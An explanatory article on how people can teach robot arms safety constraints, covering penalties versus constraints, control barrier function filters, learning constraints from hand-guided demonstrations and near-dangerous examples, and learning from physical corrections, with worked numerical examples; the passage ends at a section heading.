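# Teaching Robots Safety Constraints by Touch, Remote Control, Gesture and Labels

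## Safety constraints and the ways to convey them to a robot

A safety constraint is a condition that a robot must not violate, whatever its task. For example, a robot may have to stay at least 30 cm from a person or never tilt a cup by more than 15 degrees. Manufacturers build in some constraints, such as joint limits. Others depend on the room, the objects in it and the people nearby, and someone who knows these constraints has to convey them to the robot. Research on how ordinary users can do this draws on control theory, machine learning and human–robot interaction.

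Mathematically, a constraint is a function g of the state x (the positions and speeds of the robot, the people and the objects) that must satisfy g(x) ≤ 0. For the 30 cm rule, g(x) = 0.30 − d, where d is the distance in metres between the arm and the person. At 50 cm, g is −0.20, so the state is allowed. At 20 cm, g is +0.10, so the arm violates the rule. The states that satisfy every constraint form the safe set. Some rules apply to a whole motion rather than a moment, so *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the safe set over complete trajectories. A robot that has learned a constraint may wrongly treat an unsafe state as safe (a missed violation) or a safe state as unsafe (a needless restriction).

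Two robots will serve as examples. The first is a home arm that carries a full cup of coffee past a person and an open laptop. It must stay at least a set distance from the person, tilt the cup no more than a set angle, and never pass over the laptop. The distance and tilt limits come from *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), in which a robot served coffee while participants reached for books. The second is a factory arm that shares a bench with a worker and reaches into the same space.

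### Why a penalty is not a constraint

Robots that learn by trial and error usually maximise a single score, and the easy way to discourage an action is to subtract points for it. Suppose the coffee arm earns 10 points for delivering the cup and loses 1 for every second of movement. The path over the laptop takes 4 seconds and the detour around it takes 9. With a penalty of 3 for crossing the laptop, the short path scores 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 and the detour scores 10 − 9 = 1, so the arm crosses. With a penalty of 8, the short path scores −2 and the arm takes the detour. Now suppose a vase blocks the detour and the reward for delivery rises to 20. Crossing scores 20 − 4 − 8 = 8 and standing still scores 0, so the arm crosses again. A constraint would rule out crossing whatever the reward, and the arm would wait.

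A bigger penalty does not reliably repair this. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a penalty coefficient sets how heavily the requirement counts against the task, and that the level of compliance is a by-product. They give a small example in which no coefficient works. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, exactly at the limit. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos x + c·sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is double the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is needlessly small and cos x is at its highest. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) report a similar jump in a simulated robot task in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. A coefficient of 1 led to massive constraint costs, while with a coefficient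 of 5 the policies never learned to earn any reward.

Capping the average number of violations is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) criticizes much of the work on safe reinforcement learning for relying on it. For example, an arm that ruins a laptop on one run in a hundred satisfies a cap of 0.01 violations per run.

Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for preferences, and concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a constraint satisfied in training may fail on new data. The caregiving system in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses both hard and soft rules. The robot must always keep a minimum distance from a person, but it may break the rule "do not block the user's view of the television" when necessary.

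Task success scores do not measure whether a robot worked safely. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested large pre-trained models controlling a robot arm in more than 23,000 trials of household tasks, and found that 6–21% of the successful runs broke the safety rule. Models without extra training on the tasks appeared safe in 78–83% of runs, largely because they often touched nothing. When they did interact with an object, they broke the rule in 30–54% of those runs.

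### Kinds of constraint

Constraints differ in what a person has to get across.

| Kind | Example | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Keep out of the worker's half of the bench | Where the edges run |
| Distance | 30 cm from any person | A number, and the points between which it applies |
| Angle | Cup tilted by at most 15 degrees | A number and an axis |
| Speed or force | Slow near a face | A number, and where it applies |
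| Relation to a kind of object | No liquids over electronics | Which objects count, and what the arm is holding |
| Condition | Hot drinks only when the child is out of the room | A fact that switches the rule on or off |
| Outcome | Nothing topples | The result to avoid, and which motions cause it |

Constraints on regions, distances, angles and speeds can be expressed with geometry and a threshold. Wu and colleagues write each one as a short record of the robot part, the object or person, the quantity to measure, whether the threshold is a minimum or a maximum, and its value.

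The rule "never over electronics" is more demanding, because the forbidden space above a laptop is empty and the ban depends on what the robot is carrying. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps a cup of water out of the space above a laptop but lets a dry sponge through. The system recognises the objects from camera images, extends the laptop's measured shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and treats the resulting block as unsafe. When people steered the arm with a cup of water among books and a laptop, it spent 59% of the time in violation with no safeguard and 42% with ordinary collision avoidance. With the added rules it spent none, though violations were measured against rules that the system had generated itself.

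Those rules came from a language model, GPT-4o. When asked about one pair of objects at a time, it recovered 99% of the constraints on the researchers' own list, but four in ten of its proposals were not on that list. A language model's common sense can therefore supply a first draft, though one with many needless restrictions.

Conditions and outcomes are harder still. Peng and colleagues express them in a formal logic with two patterns, "always" (the glass is always upright) and "not until" (do not do this until that has happened). They check them at every step against a simulator that has the exact position of everything, whereas a robot in a real kitchen has only cameras. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) lets people say in plain words which obstacle to avoid, but it describes current vision-language models as too unreliable to decide whether a failure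 has occurred.

### How a safety filter enforces a constraint

A safety filter sits between the source of the robot's commands (a person with a joystick, a planner, a learned policy) and the motors. It checks each command and replaces any that would lead to a violation. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is non-negative on safe states and negative on unsafe ones. For a simple constraint, h is −g.

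Take a point that moves across a table towards a small obstacle and must stay 0.30 m away from it, so that h = d − 0.30. Checking only that h is still non-negative would be short-sighted. As Yang and colleagues note, a fast vehicle can be in a safe state and already be unable to stop in time. The standard condition, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out, limits how fast h may fall. In its simplest form it reads

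dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number. Let α be 1 per second. At 1.30 m from the obstacle h is 1.0, and the point may approach at up to 1 m/s. At 0.80 m it may approach at 0.5 m/s, at 0.40 m at 0.1 m/s, and at 0.30 m not at all. A point that always uses the full allowance follows h(t) = h(0)·e^(−αt), which shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

Suppose an operator commands 0.6 m/s straight at the obstacle and 0.2 m/s sideways. Beyond 0.90 m, the filter passes the command unchanged. At 0.50 m, the point may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s, so the filter computes the permitted command closest to the operator's, which is 0.2 m/s forwards and still 0.2 m/s sideways. The point therefore slides past the obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. If a knock or a sensor error puts the point inside the forbidden distance, h becomes negative and the same inequality requires the point to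 move away.

The choice of α determines how cautious the filter is. In one demonstration with a cup of water, Brunke and colleagues replaced h² on the right-hand side with h²/4, which cut the permitted approach speed to a quarter at every distance. Such a filter doesn't have to slow people down. In their user study, operators completed 132 bottle transports an hour with the filter and had no violations, compared with 120 an hour without it, when they were in violation 5% of the time.

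The main limit of the guarantee is that the filter may require more braking than the robot's motors can deliver. With α at 1, a point approaching head-on at 0.6 m/s has to start braking at 0.6 m/s² when the filter first engages. If its motors can manage only 0.5 m/s², no available command satisfies the condition. An α of 0.5 would start the braking at 1.50 m and require only 0.3 m/s². Such conflicts are harder to foresee with several constraints and many joints. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) works out when a solution exists for a restricted class of systems. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) proves safety for a drone with limited acceleration, but only from compatible starting conditions and for as long as the filter's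 calculation has a solution.

The filter is also limited by h, because it enforces whatever boundary h defines, even if that boundary is wrong. Control theorists have usually assumed that an expert writes h down, whereas Yang and colleagues train it on examples from users.

### Why users must supply some constraints

Some safety constraints are hard to express in a usable formula. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a tray of food through a crowded restaurant. Whether the food spills depends on the robot's speed, how the weight is distributed on the tray and what happens around the robot. A person watching can still steer the robot towards safer motion.

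People also disagree about what is too close. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walk towards 41 seated people, who pressed a button when it reached the limit of their comfort. With the robot's arms down, they stopped it at 62–66 cm on average, but satisfying 80% of them would take a distance of 88 cm. With its arms stretched forward, the average was about 98 cm and the 80% distance was 147 cm. About 36% would already have stopped it by 110 cm with its arms extended. Distances were measured from the robot's centre to the chair, so the increase may reflect the arms' extra reach, added unease or both. The participants also came mainly from one university community. Even so, their preferences varied too much for a single default distance to suit them all. *A Review on Human Comfort Factors, Measurements, and Improvements in Human–Robot Collaboration* reports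 that in manufacturing, too, some people prefer to work close to a robot and others prefer more room.

Preferences also vary across one person's body. In *SRL Proxemics*, Zhou, Takashita and colleagues (2026) had 18 people wear a pair of robot arms on their backs, steered by a hidden operator, and asked them to write rules for the arms. The participants wanted tight control near the head and torso and allowed more freedom further out. In the coffee study, one of the 12 participants described a robot that used their own limits as "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". Another found the version built from everybody's limits "overly safe". Participants rated personal limits higher than pooled ones when the robot had learned the delivery from everybody's demonstrations, but lower when it had learned from one person's. With so few people, the differences were not statistically significant.

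Gao and colleagues treat physical safety as a separate hard constraint that depends on geometry, speed, braking and sensor error, and they name the industrial standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 as sources of such requirements. On that view, the worker at the shared bench can ask for more room than the engineers' minimum but not less.

### Stopping once and teaching a rule

A stop button ends one motion but does not change g, so the arm will take the same path with the next cup. Turning a stop into a rule requires working out what the person objected to, which the button press does not show. When asked what had influenced their decisions to stop the humanoid, 39 of the 41 participants chose distance, 35 its speed and 29 its sound. A rule based only on distance would therefore not fully match what many of them meant.

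Xie and colleagues distinguish corrections from the emergency stop. A correction such as "left" immediately changes the constraint's parameters, and the robot continues under the updated constraint. The person uses the emergency stop if the robot leaves the region they consider safe despite the corrections. It may also matter who initiates the feedback. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), feedback that human co-workers volunteered was more informative about safety than feedback the system requested, even though there was less of it.

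### The channels

A channel is the means by which a person conveys a constraint. Six recur in the research:

- In hand guidance, or kinesthetic teaching, a person moves the arm directly while its motors compensate for its weight.
- A push on a moving arm is a form of correction, which is any push or command that changes a motion already under way.
- Remote control, or teleoperation, means driving the robot through a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a tracked hand; when a supervisor seizes control from a robot acting on its own, that is a takeover.
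- A gesture signal is a hand sign with a fixed meaning, such as "stop".
- A drawn boundary marks a forbidden zone on the robot's map.
- A label is a person's judgement, given through an interface, that an image, a clip or a state is safe or unsafe, or safer than another.

Researchers often compare the workload of these channels with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, as well as their own performance. In most of these comparisons, however, people taught the robot a task rather than a constraint. One successful demonstration of delivering coffee, for example, shows the robot a path that works but not how close the cup may come to the person.

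## Guiding the arm by hand to show what is safe and what is too close

To teach a constraint by hand guidance, a user switches the arm into a mode where the motors carry its weight, then leads it through the task a few times while the robot records its joint angles. The user then shows the robot situations they consider too close. A learning program fits a constraint to the two sets of recordings.

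To support the arm's weight, the controller continuously computes the torque that gravity exerts on each joint in the current pose and makes the motors apply an equal and opposite torque. The arm then stays where the user leaves it, but the user still has to start, steer and stop its mass. Large sets of demonstrations can take hours to collect, and Tuma, Monetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* that tired users give worse and less consistent demonstrations. Their controller estimates the user's push from torque sensors in the joints and makes the motors push in the same direction. In a test with 16 people, it significantly reduced physical effort.

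In the coffee study, Yang and colleagues had each participant guide the arm through five deliveries. The robot then replayed the motion and paused at four points. At each pause, participants turned the gripper to show safe and unsafe tilts of the cup. They also moved their own arm around the motionless robot to show safe and unsafe distances, so the distance limit did not come from hand guidance. A session took less than an hour and produced about 2,500 safe and 2,500 unsafe states per person.

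### Why safe motions are not enough

Safe motions alone cannot determine where the boundary lies, so the robot also needs unsafe examples, even though they are more awkward to collect. Any set of safe deliveries fits the rule "everything is allowed", which would miss every violation. It also fits the rule "nothing is allowed except the states in the recordings", which would make the robot useless for anything new.

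Safe demonstrations can leave many possible constraints open. If the workspace is divided into G cells, each either allowed or forbidden, there are 2^G possible maps. A safe motion through T cells proves that those cells are allowed, which leaves 2^(G−T) maps. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives an example with a 5 × 5 grid, which has 2^25, or about 34 million, possible maps. Four safe demonstrations reduce the number to 256, including one map in which every cell is allowed.

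### Inferring a constraint from a detour

Chou and his co-authors learn more from the same demonstrations by considering what the demonstrator avoided. If someone takes a roundabout path, every shorter path must cross something forbidden. This is a form of inverse constraint learning, which infers a constraint from the behaviour of someone who obeys it.

Suppose a laptop covers two cells of a small table, and the robot does not know that the laptop matters.

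| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | | | | |
| b | start | laptop | laptop | goal |
| c | | | | |

A straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step has length √2. The user guides the cup from b1 to b4 through a2 and a3, a route of length √2 + 1 + √2, or about 3.83. Only the straight route through b2 and b3 is shorter, with length 3. The robot can conclude that b2, b3 or both are forbidden, but it can't tell which of these is the case.

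Next, the user guides the cup from a2 to c2 through b1, a path of length 2.83. The only shorter route runs straight through b2. Its two end cells are safe because the user has just visited them, so b2 must be forbidden. A third demonstration, from a3 to c3 through b4, shows in the same way that b3 is forbidden. Of the 4,096 possible maps, 64 fit the three safe paths, and 16 of those also fit the user's avoidance of the shorter routes. All 16 forbid the two laptop cells and differ only in the corners, which no path has visited.

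In the 5 × 5 example, this reasoning reduces the 256 maps to three. No further demonstration can separate those three, because any more efficient route passes through either both of the cells still in doubt or neither.

A real arm could move more efficiently than the demonstration in infinitely many ways, so the program samples these motions. It repeatedly alters a motion by a random amount in a random direction, and keeps only motions that remain more efficient than the demonstration and physically possible. It also varies short stretches while holding the rest fixed, because a long forbidden route crosses many cells, any of which could make it forbidden. To find out whether a cell is certainly forbidden, the program assumes it is safe and looks for a map that fits all the data. If no such map exists, the cell must be forbidden.

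The method cannot identify every forbidden cell. When the user minimises path length, a straight demonstration reveals no forbidden cells, because no shorter path exists. Chou and colleagues also prove that the method can identify only the outer shell of a forbidden region. Any motion that reaches the middle of the laptop has already crossed its edge, so the edge alone explains why the user avoided that motion. This limitation matters little for an arm that cannot reach the middle without crossing the edge.

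A bigger worry is that the program has to know what the user is trying to minimise and how well they do it. If the user's path may cost up to 1 + δ times as much as the best safe one, then only routes cheaper than the demonstrated cost divided by 1 + δ count as forbidden. In the laptop example, δ = 0.3 gives a threshold of 3.83/1.3 = 2.95. The straight route costs 3, so it no longer counts as forbidden, and the program learns nothing about the laptop from the first demonstration. People who guide an arm by hand also have many other reasons to take a detour, such as the arm's inertia or not wanting to lean across the table. A program that assumes they optimise perfectly will treat those detours as evidence of forbidden zones.

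Chou and his co-authors tried the method on people's steering in a driving simulator. They treated any route with a cost below 90% of the human's as certainly forbidden. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that a route was forbidden fell as its cost approached the human's. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

Grids also become unmanageable for an arm, since three position coordinates and three angles, with 20 steps each, already make 64 million cells. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) therefore assumes a form for the constraint, such as a box with a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate, and searches for limits that fit the data. A state is guaranteed safe only if every set of limits that fits the data allows it. Suppose the rule is a single range of safe tilt angles, and the demonstrations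 include tilts of 2 and 12 degrees. Every range that contains both also contains 7 degrees, so 7 degrees is guaranteed safe even though nobody demonstrated it.

They prove that such states are safe if the assumed form is correct and the routes assumed to be forbidden really are. If the form is too simple, for example two boxes for a U-shaped obstacle that needs three, the guarantee no longer holds. Allowing more boxes than necessary restores it but may leave more states undecided. For a seven-joint arm with limits on the gripper's position and angle, the method recovered the limits almost exactly from seven computer-generated optimal demonstrations. From five demonstrations that a person gave in virtual reality, it estimated a forbidden region that was somewhat too large.

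### Showing near-dangerous states

In SECURE, the method Yang and colleagues used in the coffee study, the user supplies the missing examples. Because nobody should have to demonstrate a scald or a collision, the user shows near-dangerous states instead. The robot would have to pass through these states to reach a dangerous one, so avoiding them keeps it out of danger. This works only if the near-dangerous states surround the danger completely. If a user shows only close approaches from the front, the robot has to extrapolate to approaches from behind.

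A neural network h then learns to be positive on the safe states and negative on the near-dangerous ones. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ max(−h(s), 0) over safe states + Σ max(h(s), 0) over near-dangerous states

A safe state with h = 0.4 adds nothing to the loss, while a near-dangerous state with h = 0.4 adds 0.4. However, a network that outputs zero everywhere has zero loss without separating safe states from near-dangerous ones. Requiring a small margin, such as h ≥ 0.1 on safe states and h ≤ −0.1 on near-dangerous ones, would rule out this solution.

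The trained network serves as the control barrier function in a safety filter, which the authors call a shield. At each step:

1. The shield draws a batch of candidate actions from the policy that has learned the task.
2. It predicts the next state for each candidate and checks whether h would fall faster than the barrier condition allows.
3. If too few candidates pass, it widens the search in the directions that it found unsafe and draws again.
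4. It averages the candidates that pass and executes the average. If the average itself fails the check, it executes the safe candidate closest to it.

The last check is necessary because the average of two safe actions, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, can cause a collision. Averaging keeps the robot closer to its task than picking a safe action at random. In a simulated drive among 16 moving cars, removing the averaging raised the share of dangerous runs by 18 percentage points, and removing the widened search raised it by 68. The shield also needs a model that predicts the effect of each action, which is easier to obtain for an arm's own joints than for a wobbling stack of plates.

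*Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function* (Yang, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) describes an earlier version with no shield, which added the barrier to the policy's training as a weighted penalty. The collision rate of a simulated drone among 32 obstacles fell from 0.61 to 0.31, so the penalty reduced collisions but did not prevent them. SECURE reports a similar result from its driving simulation, where 78% of runs were dangerous when the barrier and the policy were trained together, compared with 3% when the barrier was trained first and enforced with the shield.

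### What SECURE's tests show

One test used a point moving around a circular obstacle, for which the authors knew the correct barrier. They trained the network on 800 safe and 800 unsafe states and checked it on a grid of 9 million. It missed 4.1% of the unsafe states and needlessly restricted 1.9% of the safe ones. Because the training labels came from the correct formula, these errors remain even with a perfect teacher. Where the misses occur also matters, because a little extra distance would cover those in a thin band along the boundary but not those deep inside the unsafe region.

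For a more realistic test, the researchers guided a robot arm holding a knife through a food-cutting task and recorded 450 near-dangerous states with their own arms close by. They compared SECURE with two standard methods for learning from demonstrations, behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from them. Both ignored the human arm and were dangerous in all 10 of their runs. SECURE was dangerous in none of its 10, though 10 runs are too few to rule out a substantial risk. It also finished the task nine times, compared with seven and eight for the other two.

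The striking contrast is not very surprising, since neither baseline had a barrier trained on examples of an arm in the way. The comparison also did not include a plain rule to stop whenever an arm comes within a fixed distance, which might have done just as well.

In the coffee study, the authors varied whose data the robot used for the delivery and whose for the limits. Participants gave these average ratings:

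| Delivery learned from | Limits learned from | Task (max. 105) | Safety (max. 42) | Perceived safety (max. 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | One person | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| One person | Everybody | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Everybody | One person | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everybody | Everybody | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

The version with pooled deliveries and personal limits was rated highest on all three scales, but not significantly, and it led the fully pooled version on safety by only a tenth of a point. A plausible reason is that everyone's deliveries teach much the same skill, while people prefer different limits. One participant said of the pooled limits that "it felt like the robot was aiming the coffee cup to my face". The study shows that ordinary users can supply the data and tend to like the result. It does not show how many violations the shield prevented, because all four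 versions had one and the outcomes were ratings.

Yang and colleagues also report strong performance in simulation with up to 50% of the labels wrong. This cannot be true if the wrong labels are spread at random over the whole dataset. Both of their simulated datasets had equal numbers of safe and near-dangerous states. If there were 1,000 of each and every label had a one-half probability of being flipped, about 500 states of each kind would be labeled "safe", so the labels would contain no information about safety.

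Dividing the flips unevenly between the two groups doesn't help. If 20% of the safe labels and 80% of the near-dangerous labels are wrong, 80% of the states in each group are labeled "safe". The claim could hold if the 50% refers to only one class. If half of the near-dangerous labels are wrong and every safe label is right, a quarter of all labels are wrong, but the robot can still learn from the difference between the groups. Random flips are also a poor model of users' mistakes, which probably cluster near the boundary, where each one shifts the limit.

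A shortage of near-dangerous examples is a more practical concern. The barrier worked with up to two safe states for every near-dangerous one in the driving simulation, and up to four when a simulated arm pushed a tall block. At higher ratios, it began to miss violations. A user who records long deliveries and only a few close calls creates this imbalance, so the program should balance the two sets before training.

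### Learning a barrier from what the expert avoided

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, train a barrier without any near-dangerous examples. They start with a controller that performs the task but ignores safety, a model of the robot's motion and a set of safe expert demonstrations. A second network, the constraint function, learns to distinguish the states the robot visits from those the expert visits. It marks states as forbidden if they are on the controller's preferred route but the expert never enters them. The robot then avoids these states, and the cycle repeats. Finally, the constraint function labels new simulated motions as safe or unsafe, and the barrier learns from those labels, with a kind of margin that SECURE's loss lacks.

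The reasoning is the same as in the laptop example, except that the controller's behaviour takes the place of the cheaper routes. The results depended heavily on the system:

| Simulated system | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Drone | 17.1% | 1.5% |

Most of the drone's collisions, then, came from errors in the inferred labels. A slower version of the training cut them to 9.3%. The demonstrations also came from controllers rather than people. The point robot, the car and the drone used 60 to 150 demonstrations, whereas each coffee-study participant gave five. The method marked regions far from any demonstration as forbidden, and its performance was highly sensitive to the threshold between safe and unsafe.

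Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set of states from which a violation is inevitable, rather than the forbidden states themselves. A careful driver avoids both hitting a tree and reaching any position and speed from which the car must hit it, so the driver's demonstrations cannot distinguish the two sets.

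Suppose an arm approaches its limit at 0.6 m/s. If its motors can brake at 0.5 m/s², it needs 0.6²/(2 × 0.5) = 0.36 m to stop, so at that speed the learned set includes everything closer than 0.36 m. An arm that brakes at 2 m/s² needs only 0.09 m. Including the braking distance is useful for a safety filter, which has to allow for braking. But the learned set transfers poorly between arms, because the slower-braking arm's constraint would keep the other arm unnecessarily far from the limit. Hand guidance complicates this because the person brakes the arm during the demonstration, while the motors have to do it alone afterwards.

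*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) requires even less from the expert. A wheeled robot learns from a record of the states an expert passed through, without the commands or any safety labels. During training, the program treats all the expert's states as safe and all the learner's own states as unsafe. The second assumption is crude, and becomes more so as the learner begins to move safely. The barrier still transferred to obstacle layouts that were not used in training, both in simulation and on a real robot.

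They also suggest, but do not test, adding known rules by taking the smaller of a hand-written barrier and the learned one. A state is then safe only if both barriers allow it. At the shared factory bench, the hand-written barrier could encode the engineers' minimum distance, and the learned one could encode the worker's additions.

### Elbows, lapses and dangers that nobody can stage

People who guide an arm tend to watch the gripper. A seven-joint arm has one more joint than it needs to hold the gripper at a given position and angle, so its elbow can swing while the gripper stays still. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) found hand guidance quicker and less mentally demanding than a joystick when eight people taught manipulation tasks, but they caution that it requires awareness of the whole arm. At the factory bench, a user might lead the gripper along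 a safe path while the elbow sweeps through the worker's half. If the constraint measures distance only from the gripper, the robot will learn nothing about the elbow. The constraint should measure distance from the nearest point on the whole arm, and the user should also show elbow positions that are close to dangerous.

Tuma and colleagues make guiding easier by damping the elbow's spare motion, so users don't have to control it as closely. But the elbow still ends up wherever the user happens to leave it.

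Demonstrations can also contain unsafe stretches. In the study by Vanc and colleagues, about 4% of 168 demonstrations could have damaged the robot or the equipment on replay. That figure covers joystick and hand-tracking control as well as hand guidance, and the participants were teaching tasks, not constraints. SECURE treats every state in a task demonstration as safe, so if a user briefly carries the cup over the laptop, the learned barrier allows the space above the laptop. In the grid method, a single careless pass permanently marks the cells it crosses as safe, even if later demonstrations avoid them. Replaying the demonstration slowly before training would let the user mark the bad stretch. Better still, the robot could learn from that stretch, but *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, which deals with assistive devices such as wheelchairs, reports that few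 methods use failed demonstrations to learn about safety.

Finally, some dangers cannot be shown safely. Yang and colleagues give the example of autonomous driving, where even showing undesirable states could endanger people. Speed is also a problem in the home. The coffee robot stood still while participants showed it their limits, so they chose distances they would accept from a motionless arm. They might well want more room from a moving one, since most people who stopped an approaching humanoid said its speed had influenced them. A paused arm also cannot convey a rule such as "slow near a face".

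Simulation can fill part of this gap. For the block-pushing task, the SECURE team collected near-dangerous states by knocking over a simulated block, pushing it too high, too fast, or both. The shielded arm then toppled no blocks, whereas the unshielded policy had created danger in 31% of its runs. This works for dangers that someone has anticipated and that a simulator reproduces well.

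## Pushing the robot to correct it while it moves

A push corrects the robot during a job, whereas hand guidance takes place before the robot starts work. For example, the user might shove the coffee arm aside when it heads for the laptop. If the robot treats the shove as information, it can change its later motions as well as the current one.

Impedance control, the most common way to control arms that people touch, discards this information. It makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. The arm yields to a push, which protects the person, but it returns to the path when they let go and carries the next cup toward the laptop again. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning from the push instead. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes the method at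 length and assumes that people push because the plan itself is wrong.

### From a push to a cost weight

The robot scores each possible path by its features, such as its length, the height of the cup and the distance from the laptop. Each feature has a weight, and the robot follows the path with the highest weighted sum. It learns from a push in four steps:

1. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push. The start and the end stay fixed, and the points near the push move with it. On a path of five points, a push that moves the middle one by 20 cm moves its neighbours by 10 cm.
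2. It computes the features of the planned path and of the bent one.
3. It shifts the weights towards whatever the push increased.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it for the rest of the task.

The third step uses the formula

w_new = w + η · (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

where w is the list of weights, Φ the list of features and η a learning rate. The sign is a plus because the robot maximises the weighted sum. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, write the same rule for a cost, which the robot minimises, and in that case the robot subtracts the difference.

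Suppose the only feature to learn is d, the distance in metres between the cup's path and the centre of the laptop at their closest point. The detour lowers the score by 2d², so the robot maximises w·d − 2d², where w is the feature's weight, and chooses d = w/4. With w = 0.4, the cup passes 10 cm from the centre, which is over the keyboard. The user pushes the arm, and the cup passes 30 cm from the centre instead. With η = 2, the new weight is 0.4 + 2 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.8, and the robot replans at 20 cm. A second push to 30 cm raises the weight to 1.0 and the planned distance to 25 cm. Further pushes to 30 cm bring the planned distance closer to 30 cm.

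Because the weight applies everywhere, one push can also change parts of the path that the person never touched. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a point robot passes two obstacles, and a push away from the nearer one also moves the planned path away from the other. In a simulated version of the laptop task, the learning robot kept to the desired path on its own after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path, without changing any weights, needed more corrections.

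### A learning arm against one that springs back

Losey and colleagues then compared the learning arm with an ordinary spring-back arm. Ten people with technical backgrounds, none of whom had used this robot before, corrected a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. In one task the arm tilted the cup, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. The researchers chose the correct behaviour and showed it to the participants. Each participant did each task twice with each arm.

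People pushed the learning arm less hard and for less time than the other arm, and its motion came closer to the one they had been shown. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and 4.8 for working with them, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the other arm.

These gaps are unsurprising, since the spring-back arm could not learn. Each task also had only one wrong weight. With several wrong weights, a push meant to lower the cup may also tilt it. The more useful result is that newcomers could convey a preference by pushing the arm within a 15-second motion.

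However, participants did not find the learning arm more predictable. One said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode". Predictability matters because a person standing next to the arm needs to know where it will move when they let go.

### Why a weight does not keep the cup off the laptop

The study measured how well people conveyed preferences about a task. The robot learns these preferences as a weight in a trade-off, which has the same weakness as a penalty. In the earlier example, many pushes might raise w to 1.2, so that the cup passes 30 cm from the laptop's centre. The next day, a box on the table doubles the amount subtracted for any detour. The robot now maximises 1.2d − 4d² and chooses d = 0.15. If the laptop extends 18 cm from its centre, the cup passes over it again, although w is still 1.2.

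This happens because the formula uses a push only as evidence that the person prefers the bent path to the planned one. The robot therefore makes the same update whether the person found the planned path slightly worse or completely unacceptable.

A push that is too large can also make the robot overcorrect. If the user had shoved the arm out to 60 cm in alarm, the weight would have jumped from 0.4 to 1.4 and the robot would have replanned at 35 cm, further out than the user wanted. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses only the direction of the push. As the robot's motion gets closer to what the person wants, a correction with a size has to land in an ever smaller region to be an improvement, while a direction only has to point roughly the right way, as half of all directions do. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) takes a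 similar approach, but its aim is to improve task performance. Human corrections determine the directions and typical scale of the robot's adjustments, and the robot finds the adjustments themselves by trial and error.

### Cutting away candidate constraints

Xie and colleagues, whose group includes Jin, use directions to learn a constraint. Their robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and plans again, a scheme called model predictive control. Its plan minimises

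J − γ · ln(−g)

where J is the cost of the task, g is the constraint and γ is a small positive number. As the plan approaches the boundary, g rises towards zero and the second term grows without limit, so no reward can outweigh it.

The constraint is a weighted sum of features, g = φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + … + θᵣφᵣ, so each list of numbers θ is one candidate constraint. The robot starts with a box of candidates and acts on the one in the middle. When the person corrects it, the robot keeps only the candidates that pass two tests:

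- **Direction.** Under the right constraint, a small step in the direction of the correction should improve the plan, or at least not make it worse.
- **Timing.** Under the right constraint, the current plan should still be safe, because people usually correct a robot before it does harm.

Each test makes a straight cut through the set of candidates. The robot then switches to a candidate in the middle of what remains and carries on working. The direction cut always passes through the candidate in use, so if that candidate were near a corner, the cut might remove only a sliver of the set. The robot therefore picks the centre of the largest ellipse (or, with more parameters, ellipsoid) that fits inside the remaining set.

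### A worked example with two parameters

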